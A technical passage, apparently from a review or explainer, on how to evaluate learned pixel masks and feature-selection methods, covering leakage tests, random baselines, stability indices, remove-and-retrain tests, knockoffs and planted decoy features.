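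The second check is to predict the label from the mask alone, by training a classifier on the training images' masks of zeros and ones and testing it on the test images' masks. With the top-row code, the classifier would reach about 97% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 11% for always answering "1".

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, ran this test on CIFAR-10 with masks made from attribution maps. A network that received only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Nobody had trained these attribution methods to pass information to a predictor, so a high score does not prove that a selector learned a code. Rong and colleagues give the example of a task in which the label is the side of the image an object is on, left or right, so any mask that follows the object reveals the label.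 Similarly, an MNIST mask that selects all the ink is a black-and-white picture of the digit.

Such a mask leaks by the strict definitions, because selecting exactly the inked pixels reveals that all the others are blank. But even SUWR's masks, which do not leak, could score well on this test, because SUWR chooses each position based on the values already revealed. The mask alone can therefore help predict the label, although it adds nothing for someone who also knows the revealed values.

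A low score is not conclusive either. In the coin example, the mask reveals c, which is unrelated to the label on its own, so predicting the label from the mask alone is no better than guessing. But knowing c raises the justified confidence in the revealed flip from 70% to 90%.

The condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues proved suggests a more direct test, which is to keep the revealed values, change the hidden ones and run the selector again. In the coin example, changing c from 1 to 0 makes the selector reveal b instead of a, which proves a leak. In the top-row code, replacing a 3 with an 8 that has the same black pixel in column 12 makes the selector choose column 17 instead. If the selector makes random choices, the test must compare its selection probabilities rather than single draws.

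This test is harder with 50 greyscale pixels, because two real images will rarely agree on all of them. One can instead copy the revealed pixels of one digit into another, but the result may be unlike any training image. Even then, a changed selection proves that the selector uses hidden pixels, though the effect may be smaller for ordinary digits.

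## Measurements that test the ranking

The positions of the pixels in a global mask cannot reveal the class, so a new classifier's accuracy is a fair measure of what the selected pixels contain. A picture of the mask is much more useful when shown with that accuracy and a few other measurements relevant to different claims.

| Measurement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of new classifiers on the top-k pixels | Label information |
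| The same accuracy after exchanging some pixels | Near-optimality, which it can refute but not establish |
| Overlap between top-k sets from repeated training | Whether the picture would recur (none of the three claims) |
| Change in the original network's output when the pixels are replaced | Model reliance |
| Accuracy of a new network trained without the pixels | Whether the other pixels carry the same label information |

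### Downstream accuracy and random subsets

The ranking should come from the training images alone, and settings such as λ should be chosen on a separate validation set. If the test images influence the selection, the chosen pixels may fit quirks of those images and inflate the measured accuracy. The classifier should be new and preferably unlike the network that learned the mask. Atashgahi and colleagues tested NeuroFS with a support vector machine because some rival methods used no neural network, and a neural classifier might have favoured selections made by a similar mechanism.

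The accuracy achieved with learned pixel choices means little unless it is compared with the accuracy from randomly chosen pixels. In *Embedded methods for feature selection in neural networks*, Varma (2020) compared three rankings with random choice, using 78 MNIST pixels. Stepwise pruning gives each pixel a weight and removes the pixels with the smallest weights over four rounds, with training between rounds. The gradient method averages a trained network's gradients over the images. Permutation importance shuffles one pixel's values among the images and records how far accuracy falls.

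| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 78 | Accuracy with the bottom 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise pruning | 94.1% | 13.4% |
| Permutation importance | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| Average gradients | 88.0% | 15.3% |

Ten random sets of 78 pixels averaged 71.4%, and the worst scored 32.3%. All three rankings beat the random average by more than 16 points.

Random pixels are an easy baseline to beat on MNIST, because about 38 of 78 fall outside the central 20×20 box. The baseline's accuracy also depends on the classifier. Zhao and colleagues got 76.0% from 50 random pixels, while Varma got 32.3% from 78. Varma's network had hidden layers of 39 and 19 units, and its low accuracy may partly reflect a run that trained badly. A selection and its baseline therefore need the same classifier and training procedure. For example, the 97.9% that *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* reports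 for 96 pixels can't be compared fairly with the 90.6% that Zhao and colleagues found for 100 random ones, because the classifiers differ.

Random pixels drawn from the central box are a harder baseline to beat, as is an evenly spaced grid over the box. A strict centre prior is weaker than it sounds because its top 50 pixels form a disc about eight pixels across, in which neighbours largely duplicate each other. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) also uses position-based baselines, comparing its method with centre crops and random masks of various sizes on CIFAR-10. The method, which picks patches separately for each image, was slightly less accurate with very few patches and clearly more accurate with 6 to 20.

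Results from other data can make random selection look better than it is on MNIST. *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (2025) reports that small random subsets can match the performance of all the features. One of its datasets is Gisette, where the task is to separate handwritten 4s from 9s. As the subsets grew, performance on Gisette generally rose and varied less over 20 runs. Gisette has 5,000 features, so even a 5% subset contains 250, five times as many as are usually selected on MNIST.

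Learned selections vary between runs too. *Differentiable Feature Selection, a Reparameterization Approach* (2021) reports each method's best and average error over five runs on MNIST. With 30 pixels, the Concrete Autoencoder's error was 8.9% in its best run and 19.6% on average. With 50 pixels, one of the paper's own methods had the best single run, at 2.8%, but averaged 6.5%. Another had a best run of 3.3% and averaged 4.7%. Reporting only the best runs would have put these two methods in the wrong order for anyone who can train only once.

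### *Worse than Random*

In *Worse than Random* (May 2026), Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues measured how often published feature-selection methods fail to beat random choice. They compared each of eight methods that need no labels with 100 random rankings on 23 datasets, including gene measurements, speech and images. They selected between 0.5% and 10% of the features in one experiment and between 5% and 100% in another, then measured the performance of five kinds of classifier and of *k*-means clustering, which groups similar examples. They averaged each score over all the selection sizes in each experiment.

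No method was significantly better than random selection with any of the classifiers or with clustering. Across all datasets, measures and both experiments, a method scored more than two standard deviations below the random average in 34% of cases and more than two above it in 21%. If the random scores were normally distributed, only about 5% of random rankings would fall outside that range, so the methods did differ from random selection, but more often by scoring worse.

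The image results are the most relevant to pixel masks. In both experiments, ranking by variance led to worse classification than random choice on all seven image datasets. Rajabinasab and colleagues think this is probably because neighbouring pixels vary together, so the ranking takes many redundant pixels from one region, while random choice takes pixels from across the whole image.

These results leave open whether a mask trained with labels is better than random choice. The eight methods did not use labels, although three received the number of classes. MNIST was not among the datasets, and the seven image datasets contain faces and objects that generally fill more of the frame than a digit does, so random choice wastes fewer pixels. Finding no significant difference over 23 datasets also does not prove that two methods are equal. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with a few relevant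 features among many useless ones, two of the simplest methods clearly beat random choice.

The study does make a strong case for reporting the random baseline properly. With at most 10% of the features, the best and worst random rankings for a dataset could differ by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one random draw is not enough. Rajabinasab and colleagues recommend many draws and a standardised score,

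Z = (P − μ) / σ,

where P is the method's performance and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random results. On MNIST, variance ranking and random choice are weak for different reasons, one because it clusters and the other because it wastes pixels on the margin, so a learned mask should beat both.

### Evaluation without labels

Measuring downstream accuracy requires labels, which many datasets lack. Researchers often evaluate label-free methods by clustering the data and comparing the clusters with the true classes. Arshad, Rajabinasab and Zimek objected in *Towards Truly Unsupervised Evaluation of Feature Selection* (August 2026) that this comparison still uses the labels. They argue that even setting the number of clusters to the number of classes uses information that should be unavailable.

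One proposed measurement compares the selected features with the results of a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of features that vary most. For a selection of f features, the method takes the first f of these sums and calculates the optimal transport distance between them and the selected features. This is roughly how far data points must move to reshape one cloud of points into the other. Selections with a smaller distance count as better.

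Arshad and colleagues tried four distances on eight datasets. Two had correlations of 0.26 to 0.37 with classification performance, and even the higher figure accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The other two tended to rank the methods in the opposite order to their classification performance, and on a dataset of spoken letters they gave the two weakest methods the best scores. Arshad and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and say that disagreement with accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, since the distance may capture something else.

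For a mask trained on MNIST's labels, this measurement is a poor substitute for accuracy because PCA depends only on variance. With the side-by-side digits described earlier, PCA would treat both sides alike, so the mask would score worse for correctly ignoring the unlabelled digit.

### Testing the order

Accuracy at k = 50 tests the set of selected pixels but not their order within the set, because the classifier is trained on those 50 pixels without their scores. Reversing their order would leave this accuracy unchanged, but the selection at k = 10 would then consist of the pixels originally ranked 41st to 50th.

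A curve of accuracy against k therefore gives more information about the order. *Feature Selection Using Batch-Wise Attenuation and Feature Mask Normalization* (2020) plots MNIST accuracy for 10, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 pixels, and its method exceeded 90% accuracy with 25 pixels. *FSEVAL* (Rajabinasab and Zimek, 2026) offers free software that draws such curves and includes a random baseline. Its default grid for small selections runs from 0.5% to 10% of the features, or about 4 to 78 MNIST pixels. Larger selections are less informative about the order because every ranking gives the same result once it includes all the pixels.

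The Concrete Autoencoder complicates these comparisons because it must be retrained for each k. Each point on its curve comes from a separate selection, so the 25 pixels it chooses at k = 25 need not be among the 50 it chooses at k = 50. This may give it an advantage over a method that uses one ranking for every k, since the best subsets of different sizes need not be nested.

Averaging an accuracy curve into one number makes methods easier to compare but hides where they differ. *EntryPrune* (2024) reports an MNIST accuracy of 96.3%, averaged over several values of k, the number of pixels selected. The best earlier result was 94.3%, and the same kind of classifier reaches 97.9% with all 784 pixels, so EntryPrune closed more than half of the gap. Readers cannot tell from the average alone whether the gain came from the smallest selections, where the order matters most.

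Swapping pixels across the cut-off tests the order more directly. A researcher can keep the pixels ranked 1 to 40, replace those ranked 41 to 50 with those ranked 51 to 60, and retrain the classifier. If accuracy stays the same over several seeds, the order of the pixels in that range is not useful, and the cut-off in the picture is arbitrary.

Varma's comparison of the top and bottom pixels is a much coarser test, and it is easy to pass on MNIST because any ranking that puts the always-black pixels last will have a nearly useless bottom 78. Permutation importance still failed it, as its bottom 78 pixels were almost as good as its top 78. Varma attributes this to correlated pixels sharing their importance. When the method shuffles one pixel, the network can still use its neighbour, so both receive low scores. Constant pixels may be another reason. Shuffling one changes nothing, so it scores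 exactly zero, and an informative pixel ranks below it if shuffling the informative pixel happens to raise accuracy slightly.

Swapping pixels can also refute a claim that a selection is near-optimal. There are 36,700 ways to swap one selected MNIST pixel for an unselected one. A researcher could try 200 of them at random, training a classifier after each swap and measuring its validation accuracy. The best of 200 noisy results will usually look like an improvement, so it needs checking with new seeds. If a swap still helps, the selection was not optimal for that classifier, and its accuracy was below the best possible by at least the size of the gain. Failing to find a helpful swap is weaker evidence, because 200 random attempts would miss every helpful swap 13% of the time if 1% of all swaps helped, and some improvements require changing several pixels at once.

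### Stability

A stability index measures how far the top-k sets from repeated training agree. Two sets of 50 pixels may share some by chance, so a plain count of shared pixels exaggerates the agreement. An index that Kuncheva published in 2007 corrects for this. If two sets of k features out of d have r in common, the index is

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)).

Two random sets of k features, drawn from d in total, share k²/d features on average. The index is the number of shared features above this average, divided by the largest possible excess. Identical sets score 1, random sets average 0, and sets that overlap less than expected score below 0. With more than two runs, one can average the index over all pairs of runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs.

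Suppose two MNIST masks share 30 of their top 50 pixels. With d = 784, the index is (30 × 784 − 2,500) / (50 × 734), or 0.573. But almost any method avoids the margin, so it may be fairer to count only the 400 pixels of the central box as candidates. The overlap expected by chance then rises from 3.2 pixels to 6.25, and the index falls to 0.543.

The number of candidate pixels, d, matters more when the overlap is small. Two masks that share six pixels score 0.06 with 784 candidates, which is slightly better than chance, but −0.006 with 400, which is slightly worse. The masks may therefore agree better than chance only because both exclude the margin. A caption should state which pixels counted as candidates.

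Good selections can score poorly when neighbouring pixels are interchangeable. If each training run chose one pixel at random from each of 50 interchangeable pairs, two runs would share 25 pixels on average, giving an index of 0.47. With groups of four instead of pairs, the index falls to 0.20.

Counting two pixels as a match if they are the same or touch, even at a corner, makes chance agreement far more common. With 50 random pixels spread over the whole frame, a given position has a selected pixel in its 3×3 neighbourhood about 45% of the time. If both masks are confined to the central box, the figure is about 70%, so roughly 35 of 50 pixels would match by chance. Kuncheva's formula does not allow for this, so the researcher would have to estimate the expected overlap from random selections.

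High stability is not evidence of quality. A program that always selected the first 50 pixels in the file would score a perfect 1, even though those pixels all lie in the top two rows, which are blank or nearly blank. In Varma's results, four variants of the pruning method, each removing all the unwanted pixels in one round, agreed with each other on 81% to 90% of their MNIST pixels and had accuracies between 86.7% and 87.9%. The four-round version differed from the basic one-round version in about 35% of its pixels and reached 94.1%, so the agreement among the one-round variants did not mean they had found the best selection.

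### Removing the pixels and retraining

Downstream accuracy measures how well a classifier does with the selected pixels, while removal tests measure how well it does without them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues designed the best-known removal test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), for attribution maps in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting, and measured its accuracy, taking a larger fall as a sign of a better map.

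A network may fail on an altered image simply because it has never seen one like it, so the test includes retraining. On ImageNet, the original network classified 76.7% of intact photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The altered images still held most of the information needed to classify them, which the original network could not use.

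By this test, maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than random rankings. Averaging the maps of several noisy copies of an image did not help either. Squaring those maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, produced rankings much better than random ones.

Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, and found much smaller differences between the methods. Downstream accuracy is measured on the kept pixels, so similar accuracies do not show that two rankings are equally good.

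Applying ROAR to a global mask means blanking the same 50 positions in every image and training on the other 734. Accuracy may hardly fall, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until a whole group of redundant features is removed, and recommend removing pixels in several steps to find such drops. They also warn that inputs the original model does not use should be blanked before retraining, because the new model may otherwise start to use them. This warning applies to any mask with scores of exactly zero.

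The retrained network is also not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues think that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample with two independent pixels, in which the label equals the first. Half the time, a faithful map gives its highest score to the second pixel. Removing that pixel doesn't lower accuracy, so the map does badly in those cases. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect result, even though it contains no information about any model.

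Song and colleagues then showed that the problem is common in practice. Blurring attribution maps before running the test improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. Part of the reason is that blurring makes the test remove pixels in clumps. On a set of bird photographs, removing half of each image as scattered random pixels left accuracy at 71.0%, while removing half as one random rectangle left it at 28.2%.

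Scattered pixels therefore do well in tests that keep the selected pixels, as Zhao and colleagues found when they spread their selection over the frame, while clumped pixels do well in tests that remove them. A good control should have the same shape as the mask. Rotating the selected pixels by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflecting them, gives seven other selections with the same clumping and the same distances from the centre. If the mask is no better than these in either test, its exact positions have added little.

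### Replacing pixels in the original network

Testing what a particular network relies on requires keeping the network unchanged and altering its input, but it is hard to choose what should replace the removed pixels. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan while leaving the tumour visible changed the prediction to "healthy". A removal test would have counted those parts as important.

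Black is an ordinary pixel value in MNIST, so a blackened pixel does not look out of place, but it still carries information. If the selected pixels lie on the left side of an 8, blackening them can turn it into a plausible 3. Blackening pixels that are already black changes nothing, so the test cannot detect a network's reliance on the absence of ink.

Using values from another image partly avoids both problems. The researcher copies all 50 selected pixels from a randomly chosen training image, so that they remain consistent with each other, and records how often the network's prediction changes. The combined image may still be an odd mixture of two digits. Copying 50 pixels at the rotated and reflected positions instead shows how many of the prediction changes come from the mixing itself.

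Rong and colleagues proposed a different way to fill in missing pixels, in a method called ROAD ("remove and debias"). It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those sharing an edge and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and adds a little random noise. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. This makes it harder for a network to recognise which pixels are missing and infer the class from their positions.

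Rong and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with eight kinds of attribution map. They removed either the most important pixels first, which should lower accuracy quickly if the map is good, or the least important first, which should lower it slowly. With a fixed filling colour and retraining, the rankings of the maps under the two removal orders were unrelated (correlation −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made results with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so they dropped the retraining, which cut the time for one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

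Two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. The noise is also a problem on MNIST, where noisy pixels are easy to spot in the exactly black background.

Another remedy is to train the network on images with missing pixels. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, blanked random pixels and small squares in some of the training images. They scored each importance map by the area between the curves for removing the least and the most important pixels first. On photographs of food, the training reversed the order of two methods. The score of Integrated Gradients with its signs kept rose from 11.6 to 67.7, while that of squared, noise-averaged gradients went from 31.2 to 31.3.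 The network's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.5%.

That network differs from the one trained without gaps, so its results apply only to it. The same is true of the correction Sridhar and colleagues propose, which leaves the classifier unchanged but passes its outputs through a small trained layer. Both remedies suit a researcher who can use the altered model from then on, but they are less helpful to someone who needs to know what an existing model relies on.

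### How the replacement changes the verdict

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much a deletion test's score can depend on how image patches are removed. They ran the test, in which a lower score is better, with four kinds of removal. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: black, white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the calculations of a transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches.

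| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With black patches, all the methods were close to random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. Someone who ran only this version would have concluded that none of the maps was much use. The patches were ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans, and probably disrupted the classifier wherever they appeared. With attention masking, every method in the table was clearly better than random.

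The order of the two best methods also changed with the filling, though they differed only slightly. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more, but the effect of blurring shows that a biased test can also separate methods widely. Their better argument is that attention masking puts no foreign values into the scan. Attention masking cannot be used on the fully connected networks behind most MNIST masks, so those tests should report results for at least two different fillings.

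Most of the study's maps explain the score of one diagnosis, which gives them an advantage over maps that are the same for every diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged GradCAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its result worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random result of 0.512. A global mask gives each pixel one score for all ten digits, so it is fairer to compare it with maps averaged over the classes than with maps made for the digit in each image.

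## Planting features whose importance is known

Removing or replacing pixels shows how much a ranking matters to a classifier, but it doesn't provide a correct ranking for comparison. Researchers can establish part of the correct ranking by creating a dataset, or altering a real one, so that certain features must matter or cannot matter. The simplest version is a table of random numbers in which a formula sets the label. More realistic versions add noise or a small patch to real images.

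### Invented data with a few relevant features

Before testing on MNIST, Wojtas and Chen tested their operator and selector on three synthetic datasets. Each had 512 training examples and ten features, three or four of which determined the target.

The XOR dataset has three relevant features and four classes. XOR ("exclusive or") describes a label that depends on whether two values agree. Each class consists of two opposite corners of a cube, such as (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), with noise added. Every relevant feature is positive half the time in any class, so no single one helps identify the class. Without the noise, knowing any two of them would narrow the four classes to two, and knowing all three would identify the class.

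In the regression dataset, each relevant feature has its own separate effect on the target:

Y = −2 sin(2X₀) + max(X₁, 0) + X₂ + exp(−X₃) + noise.

The shell dataset has two classes. In one, all ten features follow a standard normal distribution. In the other, the squares of the first four features add up to between 9 and 16, so the points form a shell around the centre. The average square of each of these four features is between 2.25 and 4, compared with 1 in the other class, so a nonlinear method can find them one at a time. Linear methods cannot find them because positive and negative values are equally common in both classes.

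Wojtas and Chen asked for five features. Their method included every relevant feature in all five folds of all three datasets, and gave the irrelevant ones negative scores. A random choice of five would include every relevant feature 8% of the time when there are three and 2% of the time when there are four, so luck does not explain the result. But random forests and two other older methods also found every relevant feature in all three datasets. The test is also lenient because a method can keep half of the features, whereas Wojtas and Chen kept 85 of 784 on MNIST.

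Madelon is a harder synthetic dataset. According to Liao and colleagues, it has five informative features, 15 redundant ones that are linear combinations of those five, and 480 distractors. When they kept more features, accuracy fell with all three of their classifiers, for both their own method and its rival. They attributed the fall to the distractors, which is plausible. Their selections ran from about 5 to 50 features, and only 20 features are not distractors, so any selection of 50 contains at least 30. The fall is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the ranking, since a perfect ranking could have produced it too.

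Counting how many of the 20 useful features a method finds would be better, but Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) note in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* that nobody has published which columns of Madelon are relevant. There may also be no single best set of five. If the 15 combinations are varied enough, almost any five of the 20 useful features determine the other 15, so up to 15,504 subsets carry the same information.

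With synthetic data, researchers know which features matter, so they can count both the irrelevant features a method keeps and the relevant ones it misses. Luo and Halabi generated a target from four features, some of which interact, and added 996 irrelevant ones. Over 200 simulations with 500 examples each, group LASSO kept 245 features on average and still missed 29% of the relevant ones. One of their own methods, which stops penalising a feature's weights once they are large, kept 4.1 features on average and missed 6% of the relevant ones. When they replaced the numerical target with a yes-or-no label, which carries less information, the same method kept 6.5 features and missed 16%.

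### Benchmarks that defeat neural methods

Passemiers and colleagues built a tougher benchmark, with 1,000 examples per dataset and up to 2,048 features. In the RING dataset, an example is positive if two of its features give a point inside a ring. In the XOR dataset, it is positive if one feature is above 0.5 and the other is below. In a combined dataset, an example is positive if it meets a ring condition on two features, an XOR condition on two others, or a condition on a noisy sum of two more. All the features have the same distribution, so ranking them by variance cannot help.

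The table shows the share of relevant features that each method ranked at the top, averaged over datasets with zero to about 2,000 irrelevant features. The figures come from the 2023 preprint *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*. The first row gives the expected score of a random ranking.

| Method | RING | XOR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 18% | 18% | 25% |
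| Random forest | 100% | 55% | 85% |
| mRMR | 100% | 13% | 75% |
| LassoNet | 35% | 82% | 64% |
| CancelOut, sigmoid | 21% | 67% | 59% |
| Averaged gradients | 26% | 54% | 56% |
| Concrete Autoencoder | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| DeepPINK | 17% | 17% | 28% |
| CancelOut, softmax | 14% | 22% | 30% |

The last three methods did little better than a random ranking. CancelOut multiplies each input by a learned score before the network receives it, so it is close to the masks described earlier. Its sigmoid version penalises the scores, unlike its softmax version. The mask of Liao and colleagues also uses a softmax without a penalty, although a sub-network computes its scores. The benchmark did not include this mask, so whether it has the same weakness is unclear.

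The published version used a much weaker penalty on the network's weights than the preprint, so its scores may differ, but it reached the same conclusion. Most of the neural methods failed even with relatively few irrelevant features, and random forests, mRMR and LassoNet did best. LassoNet also had trouble in the simulations in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). It was almost perfect in one case, but in four others its performance and that of other methods trained by gradient descent fell substantially as the number of features grew.

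The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the dataset. mRMR looks for features that are strongly related to the label and weakly related to each other. It was perfect on RING, where each feature is informative alone, but useless on XOR, where a feature is informative only with its partner. In *Learning Non-Linear Feature Maps* (2013), greedy forward selection similarly missed both relevant XOR features among 100, because adding either one first brings no improvement. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) uses XOR with three to five interacting features because a model has no signal to learn from until it combines all of them.

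Some of these failures occurred because the model did not learn the task. On RING, every model except the random forest performed close to chance once there were more than 32 features. A faithful explanation of a network that has learned nothing cannot identify the relevant features, so the poor scores for averaged gradients on RING are not evidence that the gradients misrepresent the network. MNIST is also much easier for neural networks because it has 60,000 training images and many pixels that can substitute for one another, whereas RING has 1,000 examples and two features that no others can replace.

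### Noise in the margins of MNIST

Clean MNIST is a poor test of whether a method avoids useless pixels, because the useless ones are nearly all black. In their study of 7s and 8s, Luo and Halabi made the test harder by adding independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to every pixel. Border pixels then varied from image to image but still carried almost no information about the digit. A central mask therefore can't be explained by weights shrinking on pixels that are always black.

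Group LASSO was the method that selected too many irrelevant pixels in that study. The tests on invented data and on altered images therefore found the same fault, which makes both results more convincing.

Even with the noise, a ranking by variance could favour pixels where the strokes fall. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ink can add up to 0.25 to a pixel's variance, on top of the 1 from the noise. With 500 images, the standard error of that variance is only about 0.06. Rescaling every pixel to the same variance after adding the noise would prevent this bias.

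Some pixels in the noisy images also certainly do not matter. At least 65 MNIST pixels are black in every image, so they contain only noise after it is added. Selecting one is a mistake whatever the best subset is. Fifty randomly chosen pixels would include about four of them, and a good mask should include fewer.

Shaham, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2021) used a different kind of noise in *Deep Unsupervised Feature Selection by Discarding Nuisance and Correlated Features*. They drew one random brightness for each pixel position and kept these values the same across the dataset. In each image, every pixel had a 20% chance of having its value added. A border pixel that drew the maximum brightness of 255 therefore varies as much as a pixel that has full ink in a fifth of the images.

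They compared three methods that use no labels. The Concrete Autoencoder chose pixels scattered over much of the frame. A method based on the Laplacian score, which favours features that vary smoothly between similar images, put about half of its 15 pixels near the boundary. Their own method combines the two objectives, and its pixels lay mostly where the digits are. Averaged over three runs, it also gave the most accurate clusters at every selection size from 5 to 25 pixels. This is better evidence than the selected pixels, since they show only one example for each method.

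The Concrete Autoencoder's scattered pixels do not necessarily indicate a failure to optimise. It has to reconstruct the whole noisy image, and because the noise is independent at each pixel, it can reproduce the noise at a border pixel only by selecting that pixel. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between reconstructing images and identifying digits. This conflict is hard to see on clean MNIST, because the model can reconstruct a blank margin without selecting any pixels from it.

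### Added features that cannot matter

Another negative control adds useless features and leaves the original ones unchanged. *KNCFS* describes adding between 50 and 500 columns of random numbers to four small medical and survey datasets, then counting how many of the original features still rank at the top. This count treats all the original features as relevant, which nobody has established, so a method could score lower for correctly rejecting an irrelevant one. It is safer to count only how many random columns rank at the top. Random columns can also be used to test an MNIST mask, because a fully connected network accepts extra inputs that have no place on the pixel grid.

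Random columns may be too easy to reject if they look nothing like real pixels. One method in *Nonparametric Feature Selection by Random Forests and Deep Neural Networks* (2022) judges importance using shadow features, which are usually shuffled copies of the real features. Shuffling a pixel's values among the images keeps their distribution but breaks their connection with the label. If a real pixel does not outscore the shadow features, its score does not justify ranking it in the top k.

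Shuffling also breaks the pixel's connection with its neighbours, which makes its shadow easy to outscore. Suppose pixel A determines the label and pixel B is a noisy copy of A. B adds nothing once A is in the set, but it easily outscores its shadow because it is related to the label through A.

Knockoffs are artificial features designed to remove this advantage. Passemiers and colleagues credit the version they used to Candès and colleagues. A researcher generates one knockoff for each pixel, without using the labels, so that exchanging any pixels with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the inputs unchanged. The knockoff of B is therefore related to A in the same way as B is. The network then trains on 1,568 inputs, and each pixel gets the difference

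Wᵢ = (score of pixel i) − (score of its knockoff).

If a pixel adds nothing to what the other pixels reveal about the label, and the method treats both versions alike, Wᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of knockoffs that win by a given margin therefore estimates how many useless pixels win by that margin. To keep the expected share of useless pixels in the selection below q, the researcher takes the smallest margin t for which

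(1 + number of Wᵢ ≤ −t) / (number of Wᵢ ≥ t) ≤ q.

For example, if 50 pixels beat their knockoffs by at least t and 4 knockoffs beat their pixels by at least t, the ratio is (1 + 4)/50, or 10%.

This is one of the few methods that can bound false selections without knowing the best subset, but making valid knockoffs for MNIST requires a good model of how all 784 pixels vary together. The method also counts a pixel as useless if it adds no information beyond the other pixels, so two exact duplicates both count as useless even if they are the most informative pixels in the image.

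A bound on false selections does not guarantee that a method finds anything, because a method that selects nothing makes no false selections. DeepPINK, which makes each feature compete with its knockoff inside a neural network, scored at about the random level on RING and XOR. Passemiers and colleagues tested its ranking and not its bound, so this score does not contradict the bound.

### A patch that reveals the class

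A positive control is a planted feature that a method should find. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) introduced Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square whose shade indicates the digit. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version with a 4×4 square in each corner. In the training images, the shade is 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 0 has white squares and a 9 has dark grey ones. In the test images, the shades are random.

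A network trained on ordinary MNIST reached 98.7% accuracy, and one trained with the decoy squares reached 72.5%. The lower accuracy shows that the second network relied on the squares, but it must also have used the digits, because it could not have reached 72.5% using misleading squares alone.

In this altered dataset, any one of the 64 decoy pixels is known to be a perfect subset of size one for a classifier that can tell the ten shades apart. These pixels are in the corners, which a centre prior would never select, so selecting one shows that the training data influenced the mask. A good top-50 selection need not consist of decoy pixels, since a second one adds no information to the first.

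### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a global mask for separating 3s from 8s would reveal a shortcut. The researcher adds a white 4×4 patch to the upper-left corner of 95% of the 8s and 5% of the 3s, then trains the network and mask with 20 random seeds. A classifier could reach 95% accuracy using only the patch. In a second set of 20 runs, the patch appears on half the images of each digit, so it is useless for classification even though its pixels vary more than almost any others.

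The researcher next checks whether each network uses the patch by running the same test images with and without it and recording how often the prediction changes. The runs with the useless patch show how often predictions change just because the patch disturbs the image. If adding the patch turns 20% of predictions from 3 to 8 in the first set of networks and 1% in the second, the first set has learned the shortcut.

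Counting how many masks select the patch is worthwhile only after that. A mask can be counted if at least one of the 16 patch pixels is in its top 50, but a random selection would meet this rule about two-thirds of the time. The masks trained with the useless patch are a better baseline. If 18 of 20 masks select the informative patch and four of 20 select the useless one, the labels caused the difference. If the counts are 18 and 17, the method is probably just selecting pixels that vary.

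| | Mask selects the patch | Mask misses the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction depends on the patch | The mask reveals the shortcut | The mask hides the shortcut |
| Prediction does not depend on the patch | The mask suggests a false shortcut | There is no shortcut to reveal |

Without the intervention, missing the patch may or may not be an error, because the digit's own pixels may make the patch redundant. A patch with 95% reliability carries about 0.71 bits of information about the label, out of a possible one bit. But Wojtas and Chen's 85 pixels separated 3s from 8s with 99.3% accuracy, which leaves at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the label. The patch can add no more information than that, so a mask that leaves it out may be nearly optimal.

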